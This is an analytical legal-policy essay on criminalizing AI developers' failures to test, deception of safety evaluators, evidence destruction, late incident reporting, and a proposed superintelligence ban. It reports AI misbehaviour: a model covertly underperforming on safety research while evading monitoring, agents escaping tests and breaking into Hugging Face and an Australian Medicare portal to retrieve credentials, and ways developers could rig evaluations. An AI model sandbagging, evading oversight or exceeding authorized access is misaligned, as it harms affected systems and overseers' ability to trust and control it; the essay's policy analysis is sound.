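A company can also be liable if one of its managers or employees commits the offence in the company's interest or to its advantage. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* gives saving money on safety checks and hurrying a product to market as examples of an advantage. Courts can hold the company liable even if nobody can identify the individual offender, which could matter when the development team is large.

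The company's fine is between 600 and 1,000 "quotas", each of which judges value at about €258 to €1,549 depending on the company's finances, so the maximum is roughly €1.5 million. The EU's AI Act already allows a fine of $600 million for the developer in the earlier example, so the criminal fine adds almost nothing. Judges can also suspend a company's licences and bar it from public contracts, subsidies and advertising, although the government decided not to let them close the business. A large developer might well fear those bans, but the new threat is mostly to individuals.

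For frontier AI, the biggest gap is in what the offence covers. The decree takes its definitions from the AI Act, which treats general-purpose models and high-risk systems as separate categories. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs outside approval under certain EU safety laws. It is usually also high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, border control and critical infrastructure. Rinaldini's example is an ordinary company that uses AI to filter job applications. The offence might cover a frontier developer if someone built its model into a high-risk system. But a model's ability to help with a biological weapon does not make it high-risk. Such help might not count as a malfunction either, because the model would be answering accurately, though prosecutors could argue that its safeguards had malfunctioned.

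The offence also took effect before the rules it depends on. *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026), a guide by the technology company noze, reports that the EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into products. Until then, a defendant can argue that no law required the measure in question. It is unclear how Italian judges will respond.

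### What "untested" can mean

Meta, which develops its own frontier models, asked the Italian parliament to narrow the offence. The company objected in *Dlgs di adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni dell'AI Act* (2026) that judges would decide after the fact whether safety measures had been "suitable", with no official standard to guide them. Industry observers in Decode39's *AI, Italy goes criminal* similarly feared that prosecutors could charge people before anyone had settled the technical standards. Meta's complaint about vagueness is a good one, even though the company has an obvious interest in weaker penalties and exaggerated these ones by presenting the draft's harshest range for tampering as the penalty for the whole offence.

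An offence of deploying an "untested" model could have the same defect, because nobody can test a frontier model completely. A test can show that a model can help with a weapon. But if the testers get no help, they may have asked the wrong questions, and someone with more time or better software may succeed a month later. If "untested" meant that the developer had not ruled out danger, every frontier model would be untested.

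Drafters can avoid this by defining "untested" through a procedure. The regulator would publish a list of tests, and a model would count as untested until the developer had completed them. Meta proposed something similar for Italy, where a person would be guilty only if they had broken a specific duty that the AI Act imposes on someone in their role. Developers can follow a rule like that, but a company could also complete an obsolete list and ignore a well-known danger. The offence of reckless release would still cover that company. The statute should also let a developer substitute a better test if the regulator agrees beforehand, which would protect people like Rhea if they asked for approval.

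Some evaluations will be partly complete. A company might run 19 of the 20 tests on the list, or run all 20 on a version that it changed slightly before the release. If any gap were enough for guilt, prosecutors could find one in almost every release. A sensible statute would make them show that the missing work could have affected the decision to deploy. (Faking the missing result is a different matter, and a worse one.)

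What a model can do may also change after release. Suppose a company tests its model as a chatbot in March, then in June lets it run software for days at a time and order supplies from laboratories. The weights are identical, but the model can now do things that nobody tested. But a company that made 50 small updates a year and spent two weeks testing each one would need 100 weeks of testing a year. The regulator should therefore list the changes that require a new test, such as new tools, weaker safeguards or a large increase in the computing power the model can use for each task.

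Meta feared that routine updates might count as "altering" a system under the Italian offence. The government explained that it meant alteration by outsiders, which should reassure developers somewhat, but it would be better to write that limit into the statute.

The definition of "deploying" should also include keeping a model available after learning that a required test is missing, as the managers did in the earlier example of the crashed software. The law should allow a few days to run the test or withdraw the model.

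### A release stopped by a test

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had failed to meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

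Here OpenAI acted on a bad test result, as a testing law is supposed to ensure, even though nobody at the company would have faced prison for skipping the test. The delay was short, since customers got a newer model within about two months. This is evidence that developers can act on bad results without a criminal threat.

But OpenAI was under other kinds of pressure. California can already penalize a developer that ignores its own published safety framework, and several officials were investigating the company over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI also set the standard itself and judged whether the model met it. A company with lower standards might have released the same model, and the public would probably never have learned the results. The episode supports a legal duty to test and disclose more than it supports leaving both to developers, but it gives no reason to think that breaching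 that duty must be a crime.

### Models that stay inside the company

A company's staff can still use a model that the company has decided not to release. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

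The Risk Evaluation Act would only partly cover models that a developer uses only internally. Its ban on deployment would not apply, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody. But a developer would have to take part in the testing programme once it took steps to start training an advanced system for commercial use, and would face the daily fine if it refused, even if it never released the model. Once the developer had joined, nothing in the bill would stop it from using an untested model internally. Italy's offence covers training and professional use, but only for high-risk systems. A law that punished only external release would give developers a reason to keep a dangerous model in-house, where it could still write the company's software, help train its successor or escape. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were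 running inside OpenAI's own tests.

Yet the law can't forbid all internal use of untested models, because a developer has to run a model to test it. Drafters could instead let developers run an untested model in an isolated environment for testing. Developers would have to complete the required tests before letting the model change the company's code, direct other agents or use the internet without supervision. The required tests should also be different, because a few hundred vetted employees are unlikely to want a biological weapon. Tests for sabotage and escape matter more here than the test in the running example.

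Internal deployment could cause harm serious enough to justify criminal penalties, and an executive who ignores warnings about an internal model is as blameworthy as one who ignores them about a public model. But a skipped test is much harder to detect when the model is internal, so licence conditions and resident inspectors are more promising than prosecution for enforcing testing. The offence of reckless release should still cover internal deployment, as well as dangerous tests run without adequate containment. Otherwise a company could ignore repeated signs that its agents were escaping and commit no offence as long as it called the work testing.

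### Why a skipped test might stay a civil matter

The best argument for a civil penalty is that executives who skip a test despite signs of danger are already guilty of reckless release. A separate crime of untested release would add only people who saw no danger and people who saw it but whose awareness prosecutors can't prove. The first group does not deserve prison. Convicting the second group merely for skipping the test would get around the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt, which exists to protect people whose guilt is uncertain.

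A supporter of criminalization can answer that anyone who knowingly skips a test for mass-casualty weapons risks other people's lives, whether or not they had a warning. That is often true, but less so of an executive whose company has run a harder test of its own, or whose model is a slightly smaller version of one that passed last month.

A civil rule is also easier to keep up to date. A regulator can add a test to the list within weeks of discovering a new danger. If a prison sentence depended on the list, companies would have more reason to fight every addition in court, and officials might leave out useful tests whose wording was uncertain. Meta made a related point about Italy, arguing that the AI Act adjusts duties and fines to the risk and to each company's role, while a criminal verdict can only be guilty or not guilty. Judges can adjust sentences, but even a light sentence leaves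 the person with a conviction. Meta added that Denmark was the only other EU country to have adopted criminal provisions when implementing the Act, and that it had limited them to fines.

### The reply from workplace safety

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is a strong precedent for treating omissions like this as crimes. Employers must protect their workers, and anyone else their business affects, as far as is "reasonably practicable". Failing to do so is a crime even if nobody gets hurt. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of London's Science Museum for exposing the public to a risk of legionnaires' disease from its cooling towers, although prosecutors had not proved that anyone inhaled the bacteria.

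Section 6 of the Act also requires companies that design, make, import or supply equipment for use at work to carry out the testing needed to make it safe, or arrange for someone else to do so. Breaching this duty is an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to prove intention or recklessness, and the accused has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. If selling an inadequately tested machine that might injure a dozen workers can be a crime, it seems strange to treat releasing an untested model that might help kill thousands as a purely civil matter.

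The phrase "reasonably practicable" also partly addresses the worry about harmless breaches. Under a 1949 ruling, a company may omit a precaution if its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk. In the earlier example, skipping the test gained the company $8 million and caused expected harm of $500 million, so the defence would fail. It could succeed if a developer skipped a test for an ability its model plainly could not have.

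The comparison is weaker on blame. British employers can learn what is reasonable from decades of accident records and official guidance, but frontier developers have nothing similar. Hart's objection to convicting blameless people applies to factories as much as to AI companies, so the Act's long history does not show that it is fair.

In practice, British inspectors deal with many breaches by giving advice or issuing a formal notice. Legislators regulating AI could copy this approach more safely than the whole Act. If a developer skipped a test but there was no sign of danger, it would pay a civil penalty and receive a stop notice, and only an executive who knowingly defied the notice would face prison.

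## Should deceiving safety evaluators or hiding incidents be a crime?

A regulator can issue a stop notice only if it knows that something is wrong, and a developer may prefer to keep it in the dark. Suppose the company in the running example does test its model for help with biological weapons, and the model gives usable instructions for growing a dangerous virus. The launch is a week away. People at the company could now:

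- rig the official test, by training the model to refuse the questions on the list but not similar ones;
- report that the model passed;
- delete the logs showing that it failed;
- release the model, learn that a customer has used it to grow the virus, and tell nobody;
- openly refuse to let the regulator test the model.

Everything on this list except the open refusal makes fines less effective. Suppose a release would bring in an extra $80 million and the fine for a breach is $600 million. With a 50 per cent chance of having to pay, the company faces an expected fine of $300 million, which is more than it would gain from the release. If a forged report lowers that chance to 10 per cent, the expected fine falls to $60 million and the release becomes profitable. The regulator would have to raise the fine above $800 million to deter the company again. The last-resort principle is therefore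 a weaker objection to punishing deception than to punishing a skipped test.

### Lying about the result

Lying about a failed safety test is easily dangerous enough to be a crime. If the failure raises a reasonable estimate of the risk to a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people, releasing the model means 1,000 expected deaths, and the lie stops officials from preventing them. The lie is also wrong in itself. The offence is fairly easy to prove, because prosecutors can compare the report with the test log and show that whoever wrote the report had read the log.

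American federal law already covers many such lies. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, a person can be imprisoned for up to five years for knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement, or hiding a material fact by a trick or scheme, in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. A statement is material if it could influence an official decision, even if it didn't. The speaker need not be under oath or talk to an official directly, so a false result that reaches an agency through a private evaluator can count. If two or more people use deceit to obstruct an agency's work, prosecutors can also charge them with conspiracy to defraud the United States, even if no one lost money.

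### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

In the best-known case of a rigged test, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

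Engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen's staff gave regulators false explanations for more than a year. They confessed in September 2015, before any prosecutions, because officials had refused to approve the next year's models.

The Clean Air Act provides only civil penalties for selling a car with software that cheats emissions tests, so prosecutors based their case on the lies told about it. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements. It paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, about $4,700 for each car with the software, and another $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the software, received 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine. Oliver Schmidt, a manager who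 had misled American regulators, received seven years and a $400,000 fine. American prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

An AI developer could do much the same thing by making a model answer more cautiously when a request comes from an evaluator's account, or by training the model on the official questions. A regulator could check for this, as the engineers did on the road, by using a second set of questions that it keeps secret. If the model refuses 99 per cent of the published questions but only 40 per cent of the secret ones, the published test is unreliable.

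But the gap would not prove that anyone cheated. Developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, which might include the published questions by accident. They all also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, which is what the test is supposed to encourage. Prosecutors would need messages or code showing that someone meant to produce a misleading score. Rigging proved in this way deserves the same treatment as lying. Otherwise, the regulator should reject the result and order a new test, which requires no finding of guilt.

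### Boeing and the acquitted pilot

Boeing's case was harder to prosecute, although the consequences were far worse. Its 737 MAX airliner had new software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Mark Forkner, the aircraft's chief technical pilot, dealt with the group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decided how much training airline pilots needed. In November 2016 Forkner learned in a simulator that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the group believed, and wrote to a colleague, "I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors said he then failed to correct the mistake. The FAA left MCAS out of its training report, and airlines' manuals did not mention it. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019, in which MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, killed 346 people.

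In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but agreed to drop the case after three years if the company complied with the terms of their agreement. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, of which $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, $500 million was for the victims' families, and $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. The penalty was less than Boeing's average daily revenue in 2018.

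Forkner stood trial alone in March 2022 on four counts of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The defence argued that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed about the software and that the company had made him a scapegoat. The jury acquitted him in less than two hours. Jurors did not explain their verdict, but the charge fitted the case poorly. Wire fraud is a crime against property, so prosecutors had to show a scheme to get money from Boeing's airline customers, when the obvious complaint was that someone had misled a safety regulator. A false-statement charge would have avoided that problem, though prosecutors would still have had to prove what Forkner knew.

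The case against the company ended without a conviction too. In 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. In 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute in return for another $1.1 billion in penalties, compensation and safety spending. The judge dismissed the charge that November, despite doubting that dismissal served the public interest.

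| | Volkswagen | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Charge against the company | Conspiracy, obstruction, false import statements | Conspiracy to defraud the United States |
| Result | Guilty plea in 2017 | Dismissal in 2025 |
| Criminal penalty | $2.8 billion | $243.6 million in 2021, and the same again in 2025 |
| Individuals in American courts | Prison terms of 40 months and seven years | One acquittal |

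The penalties were not proportionate to the harm. Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that Volkswagen's extra pollution would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States, roughly a sixth of the number who died in the two Boeing crashes. The evidence explains more of the difference in penalties. Volkswagen wrote its deception into software that could have had no honest purpose, while Boeing's deception depended on what two people understood and failed to say. A developer that codes a model to detect the evaluator is in Volkswagen's position, while one whose staff never mention that a newer version behaves differently is closer to Boeing's.

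### When nobody official asks

Section 1001 applies only to lies about a federal matter. No American statute requires developers to submit frontier models for federal evaluation, and the government's review programme is voluntary. A developer that expects a bad result can stay out of the programme without telling a lie, while one that takes part risks prosecution if its staff misreport the results. The law would be fairer and more useful if it required every frontier developer to answer the same questions.

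Britain has a similar gap. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by members of the House of Commons, lists among the weaknesses of British policy the lack of statutory powers to examine models, of independent verification of safety claims, and of mandatory incident reporting.

Fraud law covers some deception about safety. A developer that sells a model to hospitals by inventing a safety result could be guilty of wire fraud. But the Supreme Court held in *Cleveland v. United States* (2000) that a licence is not property while the state still holds it, so lying to get one does not defraud the state of property. The same rule would probably apply to an AI licence.

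Under US securities law, an executive who wilfully deceives investors about an important safety result can face up to 20 years in prison. But in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the main anti-fraud rule covers half-truths and not pure omissions. A company that tells investors its model "passed our safety tests" when the model failed one has told them a half-truth at best, but the rule does not apply to a company that says nothing about tests.

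These laws would sometimes allow a conviction, but for the wrong offense. It would be odd to convict a developer only of cheating its shareholders when it had hidden a weapons risk from the public. The maximum sentence would also depend on whether prosecutors could find an investor or customer to name as the victim.

### Perjury or a civil penalty

California nearly closed the gap with a criminal law. Drafts of SB 1047 required developers to submit certificates to the state, under penalty of perjury, about their models' safety and their own compliance. Perjury in California means wilfully stating as true something important that the speaker knows to be false, and it carries two to four years in prison.

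Start-up investors objected that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how someone would misuse their software. They were wrong, because an honest prediction is not perjury even if it turns out to be mistaken, but their objection had some basis. Parts of the drafts asked developers to certify judgements about what a model might be able to do, and an engineer might reasonably worry that, after a disaster, a jury would treat a bad judgement as a lie. In August 2024 the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replaced the perjury clause with civil penalties, but the governor still vetoed the bill.

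SB 53, which California passed the following year, also avoids criminal penalties.

| | SB 1047 before August 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Certificates sent to the state | Any statement about catastrophic risk from the developer's frontier models or how it manages that risk |
| What makes the statement unlawful | The signer knows it is false | It is materially false or misleading, unless it was reasonable and in good faith |
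| Who faces the penalty | The person who signs | The company, if it is a large developer |
| Penalty | Two to four years in prison | A civil penalty |

SB 53 is broader in one respect. It covers blog posts and interviews as well as official forms, and it applies even to a chief executive who sincerely but unreasonably calls a model safe. That scope is sensible for a civil rule but much too wide for a criminal one. However, SB 53 also treats a forged test result as a civil matter, with a maximum penalty that a large developer could earn in an hour. Section 1001 does not help much, because a lie to a state agency is not usually a federal matter.

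The perjury clause was better than its reputation, and most of its problems came from what it required people to sign. A legislature could ask an executive to certify facts: that the company ran the listed tests on the version it is releasing, that the attached results are complete, and that nobody changed the model to recognize the questions. It could then criminalize false certificates without making anyone afraid to predict what a model will do. Misjudging whether the model is safe enough to release would not be a crime.

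### Deceit and disagreement

A dispute between Anthropic and METR shows how hard it can be to draw that line. In November 2026, METR published a review concluding that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. In a separate assessment that month, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

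A company that understates a risk may be lying, or it may be reading weak evidence cautiously. METR and Anthropic might have weighed the same data differently, or METR might have had newer data. To prove deception, a prosecutor would need more than METR's conclusion, something like an internal estimate that the staff who wrote the August report believed and deliberately left out. Anthropic had also given METR the access it needed for its assessment, which makes it less likely that the company wanted to keep the acceleration secret.

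Still, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore cannot settle the disagreement themselves. A regulator with a right to see the evidence could settle it without first accusing anyone of a crime.

The Supreme Court suggested where to draw the line for statements of opinion in *Omnicare* (2015), a civil securities case. It held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it is mistaken, but that it can mislead if the speaker omits facts that undercut its basis. A developer that says it believes a model is safe, but omits the one test the model failed, should not escape liability by calling the statement an opinion. A criminal offence should also require proof that the developer omitted the test in order to mislead. If the offence covered every opinion that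 an expert later thought too optimistic, companies would stop publishing risk reports, or at least stop inviting METR to review them.

### Misleading results that nobody intended

Sometimes no person is responsible for a misleading result. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the instructions described the work as safety research and about 16 per cent when they described it as capabilities research. An earlier model showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause.

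OpenAI studied research tasks, and its results do not show that the model falsified a safety evaluation. But developers increasingly use models to write and run their tests. If a model quietly built a weak test for biological weapons, staff might send the regulator a reassuring result that they believed. Their statement would be false, but they would not have committed a crime under Section 1001 because they did not know it was false. A law without a fault requirement would convict them for trusting software that had also deceived the company's own monitors.

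As with the crashed testing software, an executive who learns that the test was defective but leaves the old result with the regulator is deceiving it from that point, just as Forkner allegedly did after the simulator session. An offence should therefore cover knowingly failing to correct an important result, with a few days allowed to confirm the error. After OpenAI's report, a developer that lets a model grade safety tests without any human checks may also be careless. The regulator would then have good reason to require checks, but not to accuse the developer of lying.

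### Destroying the evidence

American law is strictest about destroying or falsifying records. Under a statute that Congress passed in 2002, after Arthur Andersen's staff shredded documents about its client Enron, anyone who does so to obstruct a federal matter faces up to 20 years in prison. This applies even if no investigation has started, as long as the person acts in relation to a federal matter or in contemplation of one. The lie that the records would have exposed carries a maximum of five years, a gap that is hard to justify when someone commits both offenses to hide the same test result.

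Prosecutors also charged Volkswagen with obstruction for this kind of conduct. In August 2015, as the company prepared to admit what it had done, an in-house lawyer hinted that employees would soon have to preserve their documents. About 40 employees at Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi then deleted thousands of documents, many of which investigators later recovered.

Destroying evidence of a weapons risk passes the four tests if the person means to obstruct officials. It hides a serious danger, has no innocent explanation, and makes the company less likely to pay a civil penalty. Copies and messages that prove the destruction often survive. Intent matters because a frontier developer may produce billions of test records and routinely delete old ones to save storage, and an engineer who approves the usual deletion schedule deserves no blame.

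One gap remains, because no federal obstruction offence would clearly apply if someone deleted a bad result before any official matter was expected. The duty to store test logs, which would help prosecutors prove that a test was skipped, would also close this gap. Accidentally losing a log would bring a civil penalty, while destroying one to hide it from the regulator would be a crime.

### The Medicare breach

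In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. OpenAI said it had asked an experimental model, without the full safeguards of its public products, to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in communities in the state of Victoria. The model struggled to find the figures, discovered a way into the non-public part of the service, and looked through system information and source code. OpenAI said it had not authorized any of this. Its agents also reached three other Australian government sites, though much of what they retrieved was public.

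Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare statistics portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips |
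| 11 September | Staff read the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber officials have heard about it |

OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told anyone in the Australian government. The hole in the portal was apparently still open during that time, and anyone else who found it could have used it. This is the clearest harm from the delay, since OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the company wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, but later accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Richard Marles, then the acting prime minister, met Sam Altman earlier in September and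 said that Altman did not mention the breach. A prosecutor who wanted to treat that as concealment would first have to prove that Altman knew about the breach by then.

The email may also have been wrong. In it, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. Eighteen days later, the company said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials from the agency. In Australia, knowingly giving the government false or misleading information is an offence punishable by up to a year in prison. But OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, and the two documents do not show that anyone lied. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologizes for the unauthorized access and for its response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers in early October, and the company conceded that it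 had botched the handling, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

### What Australia is considering

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). The law firm Sparke Helmore's guide *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* identifies an offence of unauthorized modification of data that could apply to AI agents. But this offence requires the accused to know that the modification is unauthorized, and OpenAI did not know what its agent was doing until weeks later. By November the Guardian was reporting that the company would not face criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare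 Breach* (2026).

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. These include considering mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time and exploring protection for people who report. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes two possible crimes. One is "egregious regulatory non-compliance". The other is a failure-to-prevent offence, which a company would commit if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

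These crimes would cover different parts of the Medicare case. OpenAI could have been guilty of failure to prevent for the June intrusion even if it had told the Australian government the same day. Only the offence of egregious non-compliance could cover the four weeks in which OpenAI did not report the intrusion, and only if Australia first required companies to report. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no such duty and set no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

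Experts disagree about how much criminal law would add. In Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, Ed Santow, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, expects civil penalties to be much more useful, with criminal charges for reckless disregard of safety, as in workplace law. Michael Duffy of Monash University warns that foreseeability and fault will be hard to prove. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge to be criminally liable, because AI companies are so rich that it is almost impossible to fine them enough. Santow is probably right about late reporting, because a company gains little by waiting four weeks to report an intrusion, and a daily fine could easily exceed that gain.

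### When silence should be criminal

Staying silent is usually a crime only if a law requires someone to speak. In 2016, hackers took data about 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Joseph Sullivan, then the company's security chief, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements to keep quiet, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier breach. In 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing that investigation and concealing a felony, and he received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. Without the investigation, prosecutors could not have brought the obstruction charge.

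The reporting duty in California's SB 53 would probably not have covered the Medicare breach. The law counts four things as critical safety incidents: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The Medicare breach injured nobody, and OpenAI's account of it does not describe such deception. A better definition would include any unauthorized access by an agent to someone else's system, because the owner needs to know about the security flaw even if nobody was hurt.

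Late reporting alone should remain a civil matter. People need time to work out what happened, and in the Medicare case the government took several days to act on an email it had already received. The law should name an office that accepts reports day and night, because a company told only to notify "the government" may email an inbox that someone checks once a day. But an executive who knows about a reportable incident and hides it to keep officials from finding out deserves much the same punishment as one who lies. The dates in a security team's records, such as 12 August in OpenAI's case, would help prove knowledge. Motive would be harder to prove, though payments to keep people quiet would be useful evidence.

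### Refusing openly

A company that openly refuses to take a test deceives nobody, though it may be as dangerous as one that fakes the result. The regulator knows at once that it has no evidence of safety, and can refuse a licence, impose a daily fine or order the company not to release the model. It can easily prove the refusal because the company put it in writing. The refusal may also be reasonable, for instance if the test would expose dangerous information to an evaluator with poor security, and a judge can decide whether it was before anyone is punished.

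A tougher law would make it a crime to refuse a safety test, but the reason for punishing drivers who refuse breath tests applies less to AI companies. Britain and many American states make that refusal a crime, and the US Supreme Court allowed this in *Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016) for drivers whom police had lawfully arrested. Otherwise a drunk driver could refuse, wait a few hours and leave the police with no evidence. A model's weights don't change while officials wait, so if the company keeps them, officials can safely take a month to get a court order and test the model, as long as it stays off the market until then.

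A developer may overwrite the logs of its agents' actions within days, and without those logs nobody can establish which systems the agents entered during an incident. After a serious incident, the regulator should therefore be able to order the developer to preserve its records immediately. Knowingly disobeying that order should be a crime, even if the developer refuses openly.

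## Should building some AI systems be a crime whatever the precautions?

A developer can avoid every offence considered so far by running the required tests, heeding the warnings and reporting the results honestly. The third group of candidate offences would forbid building certain systems at all, so a developer would be guilty even with complete test logs and the best containment in the industry.

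The leading proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which would also create the federal charters described earlier. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Cappelletti reported that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, so it matters mainly as a draft for later bills.

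### What the bill forbids

The bill bans any system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence. Both definitions changed between the early summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and the bill itself, which Stan (2026) described in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

| | Early summary | Bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
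| Intelligence | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks | Exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks |
| Power | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government | Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

Under the summary, a model only as good as people at a broad range of office tasks would have been illegal. The bill is narrower, but a developer still has to work out which people to compare the model with. Suppose a regulator lists 100 mental tasks, and a model beats the average adult at 85 of them and the best human experts at 30. It is superintelligent only by the first comparison. The choice of tasks matters just as much, because a model that programs well is more likely to count as superintelligent if the list splits programming into 40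 tasks.

The software engineer Kunal Ganglani (2026) wrote in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that no model on the market came close to meeting the definition. That is plausible if the definition compares models with the best experts in every field, but much less so if it compares them with the average adult, whom public models already beat at many mental tasks.

The bill also bans any system that displays at least one of six "precursor" traits. According to an article by Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason, these are features that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological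 weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally. These verbs cover many people besides the companies that train frontier models. Someone who downloads an open model possesses it, and an investor who buys new shares in an AI company arguably funds it.

The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, and recklessness is enough to convict. The sponsors promised a "corporate death penalty", which Ganglani describes as a court order dissolving the business. Such an order would not get rid of the model, because someone could buy or copy its weights. Under the sponsors' summary, the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would deal with this by supervising the destruction of any superintelligent system.

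### The argument from irreversible harm

The sponsors mainly worry about losing control. Sanders told the Associated Press that a system smarter than people "could act independently of human control". If it did, and nobody could stop it, a fine or a prison sentence would come too late. A developer would have to build the system before testing it, so testing could not rule this out beforehand.

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders supported this argument in its September announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, by citing agents that had recently escaped from tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It also listed the three companies' promises to stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards, and said none had taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. OpenAI has since shelved one model that failed its tests but kept developing others.

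Good precautions at each company may not be enough if many companies build such systems. Suppose every developer has a 99 per cent chance of keeping its system under control. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one system escapes is about 5 per cent with five systems and about 18 per cent with 20. If a single escape could be permanent, a legislature might reasonably forbid all 20, even though each system on its own is probably safe.

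Prison sentences are also easier to justify for breaking a ban than for breaking a testing rule, because the gains from superintelligence may be too large for any fine to offset. Even the threat of dissolution might not deter a company. If a company worth $1 trillion expected superintelligence to make it worth $11 trillion, it would still gain on average by building it unless the chance of being dissolved were above about 91 per cent. The threat of prison may deter the people who make the decision more than the threat of dissolution deters their shareholders.

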